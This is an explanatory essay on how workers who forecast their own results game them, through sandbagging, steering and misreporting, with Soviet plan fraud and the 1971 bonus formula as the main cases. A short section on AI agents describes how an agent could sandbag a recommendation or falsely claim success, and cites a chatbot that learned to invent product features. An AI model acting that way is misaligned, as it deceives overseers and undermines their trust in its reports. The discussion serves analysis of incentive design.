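# Gaming when workers both forecast and deliver their own results

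## What goes wrong when one person forecasts and delivers

Organisations often ask the person who will do a piece of work to forecast its result. A factory manager proposes an output figure for the coming year, a sales representative estimates next quarter's orders, and a company's executives tell investors what profit to expect. The same people then work to deliver the result. They know the work, which gives them an advantage over an outside forecaster. Unlike a weather forecaster, they can also change what happens, and so can make their own forecast come true.

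The *forecast* is the result a worker says in advance they expect to achieve. "Worker" here covers anyone from a lathe operator to a chief executive. The *target* is the figure later used to judge the result. Factories may call it a plan and sales departments a quota, and it may be the worker's own forecast. The *principal* is the person or body that sets the reward, such as a planning ministry, an employer or a board of directors, and needs both a true forecast and a good result.

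### Why one reward struggles to buy both

The principal wants the forecast because other people's work depends on it. Suppose one plant makes gearboxes and another puts them into tractors. The tractor plant has to order steel and tyres months ahead, so it needs to know roughly how many gearboxes will arrive. In *The new Soviet incentive model*, the economist Weitzman (1976) gave this need for coordination as the main reason for planning at all. He thought the need was most pressing for goods that other producers use, where a shortfall can be a disaster and a surplus is nearly worthless.

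A bad forecast can do damage even when the worker sells all the available stock. In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen (2003) describes a large drinks company whose regional head of sales forecast far less demand than he expected, so that he could easily exceed the figure, and insisted that the estimate was accurate. The operations staff believed him, and the whole region ran out of the company's core product over a holiday season. Jensen does not name the company, and one anecdote cannot show how common such losses are.

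The principal wants both an accurate forecast and the best result the worker can deliver. These goals can conflict when the same worker can influence both the forecast and the result. A reward for matching the forecast lets the worker forecast a result that is easy to reach, and a reward for beating the forecast encourages it. If the principal rewards only the result, the worker has no incentive to forecast accurately.

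One remedy is to keep separate budgets for planning and for evaluating people. Arnold and Artz (2019), in *The use of a single budget or separate budgets for planning*, report that earlier research recommends this but that most firms use one budget for both. Their survey of management accounting executives suggests that firms do so because an evaluation budget loses credibility when it differs from the one the firm uses for planning. Many firms may therefore be accepting some gaming to keep their evaluation budgets credible.

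### Shading, steering and misreporting

The worker can interfere at three points: in the forecast, in the work and in the record of the work.

*Shading the forecast* happens before any work begins, usually as *sandbagging*, which means deliberately forecasting less than one expects to achieve. In company budgets, sandbagging produces *budgetary slack*, the gap between what a manager can do and the easier budget they negotiated. According to the American Accounting Association's *Does Involving Managers in Budgets Lead to More Pessimistic Forecasts?*, managers build slack by understating the revenue they expect or overstating their costs. Jensen describes how superiors respond by exaggerating what their subordinates can do. Neither side then has a reason to state an honest figure.

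*Steering* happens during the work. The worker acts to bring the result to the forecast, even when a better result was possible. Sometimes the worker only stops early, but steering can also waste resources. Jensen mentions a maker of heavy equipment whose managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them in a warehouse there, at great expense, to book the sales in the right quarter. At another company, a comparison of five years of plans and results showed that managers had hit only their net income targets, while revenues and expenses were at least 10 percent off plan. Revenue usually fell short, and managers made up the difference by cutting spending, mostly on research and investment.

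*Misreporting the result* means falsifying the records without changing the work. In one of Jensen's cases, managers shipped fruit baskets that weighed exactly as much as their product and recorded them as sales. Managers can also understate results. When the supermarket group Kroger restated its accounts in 2001, its spokesman said that in quarters when results exceeded the budget, some executives of its Ralphs chain had set money aside in various accounts instead of reporting it as income.

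Good auditing and stiff penalties are the remedy for misreporting, and Jensen thinks they are the only one. They do little about other kinds of gaming. Even a perfect audit may not catch a sandbagged forecast or a result that the worker controlled by stopping early, because the worker really did deliver what the books show.

### A worker who can make 120 units

Suppose a worker can make 120 units in a year. The principal wants reliable forecasts, so pays 100, minus 1 for each unit of difference between forecast and result. This is *accuracy pay*, a reward that falls as the gap between forecast and result grows, in either direction. The idea is natural, and a trade article from IBF, an association of business forecasters, recommends something similar. It urges corporations to give special attention to budgetary accuracy when they reward executives.

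If the worker forecasts 120 units and makes 120, the forecast error is zero and the worker earns 100. The worker can also forecast 80, make exactly 80 and stop. The error is still zero, so the principal pays the full 100 but gets 40 fewer units.

Since the two forecasts pay the same so far, a conscientious worker might choose the honest one, but effort and uncertainty both favor the low one. If the worker counts the effort of making each unit as a loss of 0.2, the honest course leaves them with 76 and the low forecast with 84. Now suppose the worker doesn't mind effort, but the most they can make is equally likely to turn out to be 100, 120 or 140. If they forecast 120, they can hit the figure in the two better cases but fall 20 short in the worst, so their pay averages about 93. If they forecast 80, they can hit the figure every time and collect 100. A worker who minds effort does best of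 all by forecasting zero and doing no work all year, so accuracy pay always needs some outside limit, such as a minimum that the principal insists on or a rival who would offer more.

The principal may not notice when a worker holds back output to match a low forecast. If a worker forecasts 80 and makes 80, the record is the same whether 80 was their limit or they could have made 120.

Other pay schemes fail in different ways. The table compares accuracy pay with a bonus for beating the forecast and with a plain piece rate, without deducting anything for the worker's effort.

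| Pay rule | Forecast 120, make 120 | Forecast 80, make 120 | Forecast 80, make 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy pay: 100 minus 1 per unit of error | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Target bonus: 50 plus 1 per unit above the forecast, minus 1 per unit below | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Piece rate: 1 per unit made | 120 | 120 | 80 |

Accuracy pay can lower a worker's pay for producing more, whereas the target bonus and the piece rate always pay more for a higher result. Under accuracy pay, a worker who has forecast 80 earns 40 less by making 120 than by stopping at 80. The principal can therefore end up with an accurate forecast but 40 fewer units. The target bonus still encourages sandbagging, because the low forecast adds 40 to the worker's pay. But the worker earns more by going on to make 120, so the principal gets a good result despite the bad forecast.

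Many real bonuses fall between these types. In the executive scheme Jensen treats as standard, the bonus starts at about 80 percent of the target, rises with performance, and stops rising at a cap, often 120 percent. Once a manager reaches the cap, a further sale adds nothing to this year's bonus, so the manager does better to delay it until next year. Jensen proposes that pay rise in a straight line with what people achieve, regardless of the target. The company would keep the budget only for planning.

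Weitzman thought rewards with no target might work where no coordination is necessary, but not in a planned economy, where somebody has to reveal roughly what will be delivered. Jensen also wants the forecast, but he and Weitzman disagree about whether workers will forecast carefully when no money depends on it. A piece rate gives workers no financial reason to lie about their capacity, but it also gives them no financial reason to find out what it is. Straight-line pay may not remove even the lying entirely, because Jensen cites research in which the satisfaction of meeting a goal was enough to cause gaming without any money at stake.

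Two other remedies aim more directly at honest forecasts. *Truth-inducing pay* is a formula under which workers earn the most by forecasting what they expect. Soviet planners introduced one in 1971, and scoring rules apply a similar idea to probability forecasts. *Separation* assigns forecasting and delivery to different people or bodies. The forecaster then cannot influence the result but usually knows less about the work.

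### One period and many

The example covers a single year, so it shows only the one-period problem, in which a manager gets an easy target by forecasting low. Weitzman also described a many-period problem, which comes from the habit of using this year's performance as a starting point for next year's target. Managers may then hold back because a good result now makes next year harder, which is called the *ratchet effect*. It leads them to do less than they could, whatever the target, whereas the one-period problem is that they understate what they could do.

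The target bonus in the table shows how strong the pull can be. Let the principal now set the target, and let each year's target equal the previous year's output. A unit that the worker adds this year earns 1 now and costs 1 next year, when the target stands one unit higher. Over *n* years all the intermediate outputs cancel, and the worker's total pay is

50*n* + (output in the last year) − (target in the first year).

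Extra output in any year before the last earns the worker nothing overall, so if it takes any effort, the worker is better off withholding it. In practice, the incentive to withhold remains but is usually weaker than in this calculation, because planners base new targets only partly on past results, and workers change jobs or care less about next year than about this one.

The ratchet also helps to conceal sandbagging. A worker with a far too easy target could beat it by half, but the principal would then see how easy it was. Weitzman observed that managers facing a ratchet will not ordinarily overshoot by a conspicuous margin. Accuracy pay creates a similar worry even without a formal ratchet, because a worker who delivers 120 one year will have difficulty defending a forecast of 80 the next.

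When the target is out of reach, the same incentives can make a bad year worse. Weitzman thought the ratchet might tempt enterprises to fail badly when their plans were overambitious. Jensen describes company managers who, once they have lost this year's bonus, move future expenses into the current year and turn a small loss into a large one to make next year's bonus easier to earn.

### When the reward comes

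In all these cases the worker is rewarded at delivery, and the forecast tends to be too low. If the worker gains earlier, because the forecast gets the project approved or funded, it tends to be too high.

Public works are the best-known case. In the construction magazine ENR, researchers who had surveyed several hundred projects in more than 20 countries wrote that approval seemed to go with underestimated costs and overestimated revenue. The overruns and debts came after the promoters had won approval. Young companies also overstate their prospects when seeking money. IESE Insight, a business-school publication, describes a study of firms seeking venture capital that overstated their profits by an average of 35 percent in one-year forecasts and 122 percent in five-year forecasts. Firms may inflate their forecasts because funding comes before results, but these figures don't prove it. Entrepreneurs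 are optimistic, and an honest optimist's forecasts would also be further off at five years than at one.

Company managers make a better test, because they face both kinds of reward. When they ask for capital, they exaggerate what their projects will deliver. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Games Managers Play at Budget Time* describes managers who use spin and manipulation to win funding for ideas that the figures alone would not justify. When managers negotiate the annual budget on which their bonus depends, Jensen describes them emphasizing the reasons they might miss the plan. Temperament cannot easily explain a bias that changes direction depending on what managers are negotiating. Still, both accounts rest largely on their writers' experience inside companies, and neither is based on following the same managers through both kinds of negotiation.

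A contractor can face both pressures on the same job. Quoting a low cost helps win the contract. Once the contract is secure, a contractor who bears part of any overrun benefits from a high official estimate.

### The same position for an AI agent

An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, can hold the same double role if it recommends a course of action, helps to carry it out, and receives a reward when the outcome matches the recommendation. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives the example of a provider on an agent marketplace that suggests a plan and predicts whether it will work, and warns against letting an adviser's report influence the measure that determines the adviser's pay. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that a shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that the products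 lacked, which is another case of the high forecast. The chatbot became more truthful when trained with *hindsight feedback*, in which the rater judges advice after seeing its consequences or a simulation of them. However, that chatbot only gave advice, and simulated customers made the purchases. If the reward depends on agreement between recommendation and outcome, an agent that also does the work could earn it by recommending something modest and delivering exactly that. If nobody verifies the outcome, the agent could just claim success, which is the report that earns the most in the simple model of *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026). Training does not necessarily lead to such gaming. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for both success and accurate confidence, and in one simulated household environment it completed 19 to 20 percent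 of its tasks, compared with 20 percent before training.

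## Soviet managers and the fulfilment of the plan

From the end of the 1920s, the Soviet state gave factories and farms output targets, called plans, and relied on their managers to say how much they could produce. The Politburo, the committee at the top of the Communist Party, set the priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, and ministries and local authorities divided them among factories, farms and offices. As Harrison describes in *Forging Success* (2010), industrial quotas were usually in rubles at fixed prices, while quotas for food and timber were in weight or volume.

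Orders went down this chain and information came back up. *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (Harrison, 2005) explains that superiors had a right to know everything but couldn't handle the detail, so they had to let subordinates select and summarise it. The subordinates had their own reasons for leaving things out.

In *Soviet Planning*, Kushnirsky describes how plans were made between 1965 and 1980. He spent almost 14 years at a research institute of Gosplan, the central planning agency, before emigrating. An enterprise's managers drafted a production plan from the targets they had received and the supplies they hoped to get, then calculated the materials they would need. Planners added up these requests, altered the figures and sent them back. What managers told the planners about capacity and needs was in effect a forecast, and it provided much of the information behind the plan, which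 was the managers' target.

### The bonus at 100 percent

Soviet managers had to fulfil the plan whether they wanted money, promotion or a quiet life. The economist Joseph Berliner drew on the testimony of emigrants for his 1957 book *Factory and Manager in the USSR*. According to his figures, as reported by Harrison, a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent. A director with a salary of 1,000 rubles would typically collect 1,200 to 1,500 rubles for reaching 100 percent of the plan, but only 1,000 for reaching 99 percent. The rest of the management team shared in the gains. Repeated failure could bring reprimands, a transfer and lasting damage to a career.

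Because the bonus jumped at a single point instead of rising with every unit, a director heading for 99 percent of the plan had a very strong reason to find the last one percent somehow. One heading for 80 percent had little to gain from struggling up to 85, and might do better to save the output for next month.

Managers could also earn generous rewards for exceeding the plan, but those who lied about their results seldom claimed to have exceeded it by much. In the 16 cases of fraud for which Harrison had the claimed figure, the lowest claim was 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent. He takes this as a sign that managers feared the ratchet effect, in which exceeding one plan leads to a higher one next time. But they might also have kept their claims low because 100 percent was enough to secure the bonus and a bigger lie would be easier to notice.

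### How managers reached the figure

Managers protected themselves first of all by hiding capacity. They kept surplus machines, materials, workers and even land that the planners didn't know about. These reserves were illegal, and planners who learned of them would have put them to use. Harrison's files contain only a few such cases, including a textile factory near Vladimir with more machines than its plan provided for and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan whose undeclared fields made its yields look higher. Some managers acted out of greed, but even an honest manager needed a reserve, because supplies often failed to arrive and superiors could raise a quota without warning.

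One experiment suggests how many surplus workers a plant could hold. In 1967 the authorities fixed the total wages of a chemical plant at Shchekino and let its managers raise individual pay if they could meet the plan with fewer people. The plant shed 853 workers in less than two years, roughly a tenth of its workforce by Kushnirsky's estimate. A single plant in a special experiment may not have been typical, but Kushnirsky thought enterprises' demands for more workers were artificial.

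Enterprises also overstated the materials they needed. Each had norms for the materials that went into a unit of output, and the organisations above it couldn't check the technical documents. According to Kushnirsky, Gosplan therefore took the previous year's actual consumption and cut it by an obligatory amount. If the cut is 5 percent, a manager who got by on 100 kilograms of steel per machine last year is allowed 95 this year, which may be too little. A manager who used 110 is allowed 104.5 and still has some to spare. The cut hit managers with no padding hardest, so enterprises set their norms high enough to allow for it.

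When output still fell short, managers could borrow from the next month. Berliner's informants said that they often decided to "prolong the day", or the month, by counting later output towards the current plan. In August 1943, managers at a tank factory in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, told Moscow that they had met the month's plan in full, but they didn't complete it until 15 September. By 30 September they were 44 percent short of that month's plan. The provincial party secretary didn't expose them, but told the director to make up the difference by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 percent of the September plan. It didn't reach that figure until 15 October, and it reported no output for the first half of October. Meanwhile the minister had congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew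 they hadn't earned it and grumbled, which Harrison thinks is probably how the scheme came to light.

Borrowing output from next month to meet this month's plan adds nothing to total output. It makes next month's plan harder to meet, so managers are more tempted to borrow again.

Managers could also reach the planned figure by choosing products that raised it. Before 1965 the main indicator was the gross value of output, which included unfinished goods, so a factory could fulfil its plan by piling up half-made products. Kushnirsky adds that managers understated their unfinished goods in the planning accounts and overstated them in the final ones. After 1965 planners switched to sales revenue, and managers turned to products that used a lot of material. They could then exceed the plan in rubles while making too few items. Energy producers tried to sell other enterprises as much power as possible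 at the end of the year, until the authorities dropped the indicator for electricity and gas in 1974–75.

Managers could also meet their targets by delivering worse goods. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water supplies, drainage and heating, and some had no roofs. Much the same had happened in the two previous years, and repairs to the housing added in 1959 cost 11 million rubles. The city executive had illegally reduced its building plan for that year, failed to complete it properly and shared out a million-ruble bonus for fulfilling it.

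Finally, managers could meet the plan by reporting goods that did not exist. The Russian term for these goods was *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Plans had the force of law, so false reporting was a crime. It was also hard to do alone, because somebody was supposed to have received the goods.

### Why buyers covered for suppliers

Buyers would seem to be a natural check on false reports. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of an enterprise that reports meeting its full quota of 100 tons of steel but delivers 70. The state purchaser and the users further down the line are left 30 tons short, so they all have a reason to complain.

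Yet buyers often signed for missing goods, because they could expect worse treatment if they lost the supplier's goodwill. Kushnirsky describes purchasers as having no economic rights and agreeing to any terms that suited the supplier. Some did complain, and the State Arbitration Committee examined thousands of broken contracts every year. But it was often safer for a buyer to sign for the missing 30 tons and hope to receive them next month. Harrison notes that this arrangement broke down when the arrears grew large enough to threaten plans further down the supply chain.

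In farming, buyer and seller could both fulfil their plans with goods that didn't exist. In November 1960 the government of Ukraine was short of potatoes for its industrial east, and let farms meet the plan with certificates promising potatoes in the spring. The collective farms of one district, Ovruch, "sold" 2,000 tons to the state procurement office at 340 rubles a ton. If they failed to deliver, they had to pay the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. In spring the farms had no potatoes to ship, and the workers of eastern Ukraine went hungry. The farms had received 680,000 rubles and had to pay 1.4 million, so they lost 720,000. On paper, however, they had met their plan, and the procurement office had bought and resold 2,000 tons at the planned margin.

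### What Harrison found in the archives

Emigrants had generally told Western researchers that small deceptions were everywhere, but that large ones were rare because they were dangerous. Once historians could use the Soviet archives, Harrison compared these impressions with two sets of records.

On 16 July 1946 the government issued a secret decree against pripiski and criticised prosecutors and courts for being too soft on them. Courts around the country held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. By January 1947 they had tried 249 people and convicted 242. Judges typically imposed prison terms, but sentenced four people to death. Harrison's dataset consists of the 59 trials that justice ministries summarised for Moscow.

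The second comes from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. In the late 1950s it received more than 10,000 petitions a year and took up about 1,000. Harrison found 101 investigations of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962. The commission upheld 88 of the complaints and rejected 13.

| | Trials | Party investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Proven cases | 59 | 88 |
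| People accused | 163 | 454 |
| Average number accused per case | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Largest number accused in one case | 12 | 76 |
| Average fraud as a share of the plan | 25% (10 cases) | 22% (29 cases) |
| Average loss in rubles | 124,000 (29 cases) | 1,675,000 (46 cases) |

These exaggerations were large compared with the average monthly wage, which was about 570 rubles in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961. But officials probably picked out the more striking cases, so the average amounts describe the frauds that reached Moscow, not the typical fraud. Harrison thinks that minor frauds outnumbered the recorded ones by more than a hundred to one. His estimate relies on surveys of modern scientists, who admitted to lesser misconduct 17 times as often as to fabricating data, and these surveys are weak evidence about Soviet factory directors.

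The evidence of collusion is firmer. Local party or government officials, who looked good when the enterprises under them met their plans, made up about a fifth of the accused in the party files but only about 5 percent of the defendants in court. Harrison also argues that rings of three to five people avoided detection best, because they were big enough for members to back up one another's stories and small enough to hold together. He infers this from the shortage of such rings among detected cases. The shortage is clear in the trials but less so in the party files, where 34 of 86 cases involved three to five people.

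Punishment depended heavily on whether the courts or the party handled the case. In the 1946–47 trials, each additional defendant was associated with about five more months on the average sentence and about a year more on the longest, after allowing for the size of the fraud. The party was much more lenient, although its cases were bigger. It settled four out of five with a transfer or something milder, and considered prosecution in only one out of seven. Harrison found no relation between the party's penalties and the size of the fraud.

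### Did managers cheat equally every year?

Western economists wanted to know whether they could trust Soviet growth figures. In 1956 Alec Nove offered a reassuring argument, which he called the law of "equal cheating". Managers exaggerated output, he accepted, but he saw no reason why they should do so more in one year than in another. If reports are always 5 percent too high, the growth rate calculated from them is still correct. But if the exaggeration rises from 5 to 10 percent, an economy with no growth appears to have grown by nearly 5 percent. Gregory Grossman and Stephen Shenfield suspected that managers lied more when plans were more ambitious.

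The party files Harrison studied are evidence against Nove's view. The number of fraud cases peaked during the war, again in 1952 and most sharply in 1960, and fell to zero or close to it after each peak. Harrison gives two reasons to doubt that stricter policing explains this pattern. First, a crackdown should catch smaller offences that investigators used to ignore, but the frauds were larger in the years with more cases. Second, the control commission apologised in 1961 for neglecting warnings about farm fraud, so extra vigilance can hardly have caused the 1960 peak.

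There were fewer than five cases a year on average, so the exact shape and the cause of these waves are uncertain. In 2010 Harrison found no obvious trigger in economic conditions and suggested that managers copied one another. In his 2016 entry he leaned towards Shenfield's view that fraud rises and falls with the pressure of the plan. Figures for single years are less reliable than long-run growth rates, which Harrison thinks fraud is unlikely to have distorted much, partly because output counted a month early has to be left out of the next month's figure.

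### The Riazan affair

The peak of 1960 coincided with a scandal that began with too high a promise. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the country to match the United States in meat consumption per head by 1965, and chose Riazan, a farming province southeast of Moscow, to lead the way. Its party chief, Aleksei Larionov, had close ties to Khrushchev and was famous for tripling milk yields in five years. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) cites later testimony from local officials that those milk figures were also partly false.

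Riazan's quota for 1959 was 51,000 tons of meat, a little more than the region had delivered the year before. On 30 December 1958 the provincial party conference pledged 75,000. Within days an official from Moscow arrived and asked for 150,000 tons, or "three plans", supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf. Larionov agreed and announced the new figure on 3 January, and *Pravda*, the party newspaper, soon carried it on the front page. Larionov was thus publicly responsible for a forecast that his superiors had asked him to make.

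By 1 October the province was still 25,000 tons short of its second plan. It then supposedly supplied 26,300 tons in ten days. There weren't enough cattle left for a third plan, but Larionov pursued one anyway. He called in the district heads and had two trusted allies promise first, which made it hard for the others to refuse. One of them recalled that nobody asked how he would do it. A "meat commission" then seized livestock from farms and households, telephoning at night to demand hundreds of tons by morning. Farms gave up light and young animals they needed to rebuild their herds.

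In December 1959 Riazan announced 150,000 tons of meat, but it had really produced about 60,000. A commission from Moscow later worked out where most of the rest had come from. Riazan's agents had bought 39,500 tons in neighbouring provinces and even in Moscow shops, for 237 million rubles. This was legal, but it added no meat to the country's supply. Another 31,200 tons consisted of thin cattle that officials had weighed for the plan but left on the farms to fatten. Officials counted some of these animals twice and invented others. The last 16,800 tons, probably an underestimate, came from sales on paper. Shops that were supposed to sell some of the extra meat to local people sold it back to the farms, which submitted it again as new. With the real deliveries, these amounts come to 147,500 tons.

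Larionov had pledged 200,000 tons for 1960. The farms were almost 350 million rubles in debt, the campaign had killed hundreds of thousands of cattle, and other provinces were making similar promises and competing for the same animals. On 22 September 1960, on the eve of his dismissal, Larionov killed himself. The scandal became public in January 1961. In the following months Khrushchev removed more provincial party chiefs than at any other time after Stalin. In Riazan the party expelled five leading officials, but nobody was prosecuted.

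An impossible promise may not be enough to produce fraud on this scale. Gorlizki compares Riazan with Kirov, another farming province with a domineering party chief. Kirov's pledge for 1960 started at 130,000 tons and rose to 180,000, a figure one local official said the province could not have reached even by slaughtering every animal. Yet in the first half of that year its officials issued false receipts for no more than 895 tons. Gorlizki's explanation is that Larionov had kept and promoted the same district heads for years, so they trusted one another to lie, while his counterpart in Kirov sacked people too quickly for such trust to grow. The comparison covers only two provinces, but it fits Harrison's evidence that large frauds required several people to collude.

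Harrison concludes that, because the target in Riazan was absurd, false reports did less damage than an honest attempt to meet it would have done. If Larionov had cheated less, he would have had to slaughter more livestock, and consumers would have been worse off in the end.

### Why the remedies were weak

Stalin couldn't trust managers' reports, so he set up separate bodies for planning, auditing and party discipline. These were expensive, and he didn't trust the inspectors either. In Riazan, inspectors noticed the fraud but their superiors stopped them. A senior statistician in Moscow grew suspicious of the 26,300 tons and sent two officials to the province in October 1959. Larionov demanded their recall and got it. His superiors had publicly praised his pledge, so they had little wish to learn the truth.

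In the 1970s Kushnirsky's institute sent teams to assess what a sample of enterprises could really produce, while other researchers spent more than ten years looking for a formula to measure how demanding a plan was. Kushnirsky thought the inspections worked better than the formula, but that neither made managers accept demanding plans.

Criminal law was harsh but rarely used. During the 1946–47 campaign, courts in Russia, the largest republic, never heard more than about 40 cases a month, and by June 1947 its justice minister was asking to stop the monthly reports because there was so little to report. In 1948, by contrast, Soviet courts jailed more than 300,000 people for stealing state property. Harrison suggests that the authorities were lenient with managers because they were hard to replace and because everyone had to break some rules to do their jobs. A superior often couldn't tell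 whether a manager had lied for personal gain or to rescue a mistaken plan. After Riazan the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting, but people who worked in the system later still described fraud as common.

That left whistle-blowers, who often knew exactly what was going on. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a district procurement office in Riazan, wrote to Khrushchev and to the control commission. He said that farms and shops had fulfilled the plan by exchanging papers for three or four days, and asked where the meat was. Within five weeks the district party chief called a meeting at which 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a degenerate. More than 60 local notables signed a statement saying he was lying, and he backed down. Officials in another Riazan district answered a similar warning with a letter signed by about 60 people.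 A senior official in Moscow later asked how anyone there could have failed to believe so many comrades.

None of these remedies changed the bonus, so directors who reached only 99 percent of the plan still lost a large part of their salary. Harrison draws a modern parallel with a 2009 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. In that survey, 6.6 percent of companies whose senior executives had no performance pay reported accounting fraud, compared with 15.5 percent of companies where performance pay made up more than half of senior executives' pay. Companies that pay large bonuses may differ in other ways, so the survey doesn't prove that the bonuses caused the fraud. Soviet planners eventually tried to change the bonus itself with the formula they introduced in 1971.

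## The Soviet bonus formula of 1971

A 1965 Soviet reform tried to encourage ambitious plans by paying an enterprise more for planned output than for output beyond the plan. *Motivational and Information Aspects of the Reward Systems* (Wang, 1993) reviews a 1973 article by the economist Ellman, which reports that enterprises continued to adopt slack plans. In 1971 the government introduced a more elaborate scheme, in which each enterprise chose its own target and received a bonus that depended partly on how high that target was. Weitzman based his 1976 model on the rules printed in the newspaper *Ekonomicheskaya Gazeta*. The scheme was compulsory for every enterprise, though some were still converting to it when he wrote.

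Soviet enterprises had a tradition of *counterplans*, in which workers proposed to do more than the state had asked. Wikipedia's *Counterplan (Soviet planning)*, which draws on the Great Soviet Encyclopedia, traces the idea to the Karl Marx Plant in Leningrad in June 1930. Counterplans were part of the campaigns of "socialist competition" between workplaces. The 1971 formula attached a fixed sum of money to each extra unit promised.

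### Three stages

First, the planners give the enterprise a tentative target, a tentative bonus fund for meeting it and three coefficients, β, α and γ. The enterprise can use the fund for various purposes, including bonuses for managers and workers.

In the second stage, the enterprise chooses its own target, which may be higher or lower than the tentative one. Its planned bonus changes by β for each unit of difference:

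planned bonus = tentative bonus + β × (chosen target − tentative target)

Then it produces. Each unit above its chosen target adds α to the bonus, and each unit short of it takes away γ:

bonus paid = planned bonus + α × (output − chosen target), if output reaches the target

bonus paid = planned bonus − γ × (chosen target − output), if it falls short

The scheme works only if 0 < α < β < γ. Soviet planners knew this, and their published standards required α to be at least 30 percent below β and γ to be at least 30 percent above β.

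Suppose the tentative target is 100, the tentative bonus is 50, and the coefficients are α = 0.7, β = 1 and γ = 1.3. A plant knows for certain that it will make 120 units. Its bonus depends on what it declares:

| Target the plant declares | Planned bonus | Adjustment for making 120 | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | +28 | 58 |
| 100 | 50 | +14 | 64 |
| 120 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 140 | 90 | −26 | 64 |

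The plant does best by truthfully declaring 120. Below 120, each unit added to the declaration raises the bonus by 0.3, because a declared unit earns 1 and an undeclared one earns only 0.7. Above 120, each added unit lowers the bonus by 0.3, because it adds 1 to the planned bonus but creates a shortfall that deducts 1.3.

With these numbers, the two payment rules come down to one:

bonus paid = 50 + (output − 100) − 0.3 × (gap between chosen target and output)

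The formula is thus a piece rate of 1 per unit combined with a small amount of accuracy pay. The piece rate fixes a problem with pure accuracy pay, under which a worker who had forecast 80 lost money by making more than 80. A plant that has declared 80 under the Soviet formula still earns 0.7 for every unit above it. If the planners set all three coefficients equal, the accuracy part disappears and the plant's bonus no longer depends on what it declares. If they set β to zero, the formula becomes the ordinary target bonus, and the plant gains by declaring as little as it can.

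### A plant that isn't sure what it can make

Few plants know their output in advance. Let *p* be the probability that output will reach the declared target. Raising the target by one unit gains the plant β − α if output reaches it, and loses γ − β if it doesn't. The plant should keep raising the target until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

*p* × (β − α) = (1 − *p*) × (γ − β)

which gives

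*p* = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

With the coefficients above, *p* is 0.3 divided by 0.6, or one half, so the plant declares its median output, the figure it is as likely to exceed as to miss. If a plant's limit is equally likely to be 100, 120 or 140, like that of the worker in the first section, and we ignore effort, it earns 66 on average by declaring 120, 64 by declaring 100 or 140, and 58 by declaring 80. Under accuracy pay, the same worker did best by forecasting 80 and producing exactly that.

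Hildebrandt (1976), in *The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models*, pointed out that choosing how much output to declare is a familiar problem in inventory theory. A shopkeeper who orders too much pays to store the unsold goods, and one who orders too little loses sales. The best order depends on the ratio of the two costs. For the Soviet plant, declaring a unit too many costs γ − β, and declaring a unit too few costs β − α.

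Planners could therefore choose how cautious a forecast they wanted. If they raised γ to 1.9 and left the other coefficients alone, the plant would declare a figure it expected to reach three times out of four. If instead they cut α to 0.4, it would declare one it expected to reach one time in three. Weitzman recommended setting the coefficients according to how the product was used. β should reflect the value of an extra unit promised in advance, α the value of an extra unit that was not promised, and γ the damage from falling one unit short. For raw materials and basic parts, γ should be high, because a shortage spreads to everything made from them. Weitzman found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the coefficients.

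A planner also has to know what sort of forecast the formula produces before adding up the figures. Suppose a plant makes 120 units in four years out of five, but only 60 in the fifth because a furnace fails. It honestly declares its median output, 120, but its average is 108. A planner who adds up the declarations of ten such plants expects 1,200 units but gets an average of 1,080 a year.

Forecasts are harder to interpret when managers dislike risk. In the three-way example, a plant that declares 120 earns between 44 and 84, depending on luck, while one that declares 100 earns between 50 and 78. A manager who dislikes risk may well declare 100, giving up 2 units of average bonus for the narrower range. Weitzman showed that a planner who doesn't know how much the manager dislikes risk can conclude only that the plant will meet its target with at least the probability in the formula.

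### Working up to the target and stopping there

So far, output has depended only on luck. Weitzman then let the plant make more units through extra effort, at a constant cost per unit. Suppose the plant has declared 120, is heading for 110, and counts the effort of making each extra unit as a loss of 1.1. Each unit short of 120 would reduce its bonus by 1.3, so it makes the ten missing units. Each unit beyond 120 would add only 0.7, so it stops there. It would do the same at any effort cost between α and γ. Above γ, it would accept the shortfall, and below α, it would keep producing past the target.

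Weitzman found that a plant that takes this into account declares by the same rule as before, with the cost of effort in place of γ. At an effort cost of 1.1, the probability that ordinary effort will reach the declared figure is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or one quarter. In the other three years out of four, the plant reaches the figure through extra effort. The rule requires an effort cost above β. If an extra unit always cost less effort than β, the plant could gain by raising its promise without limit.

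In reality, each extra unit usually takes more effort than the last. Miller and Thornton studied this case in 1978, and Wang sets out their result. In a very bad year, the plant stops short of its target when the effort of making another unit outweighs γ. In a very good year, it beats the target and stops when that effort outweighs α. In the years between, it hits the target exactly.

Suppose the first extra unit costs the plant 0.05, the second 0.10, the third 0.15 and so on. Under a plain piece rate of 1, the plant always produces 20 extra units. Under the formula, it will add up to 26 units to avoid a shortfall, but only 14 if it has already reached its target. If the five levels of ordinary output in the table are equally likely, the plant does best to declare 120.

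| Output with ordinary effort | Output under a piece rate of 1 | Output under the formula, target 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 110 | 116 |
| 94 | 114 | 120 |
| 100 | 120 | 120 |
| 106 | 126 | 120 |
| 110 | 130 | 124 |

This is steering, and a planner who needs gearboxes for a tractor plant will welcome it, because output ranges over 8 units instead of 20 and is exactly what the gearbox plant promised in three years out of five. Weitzman counted this as a benefit, since planners could rely on the target more.

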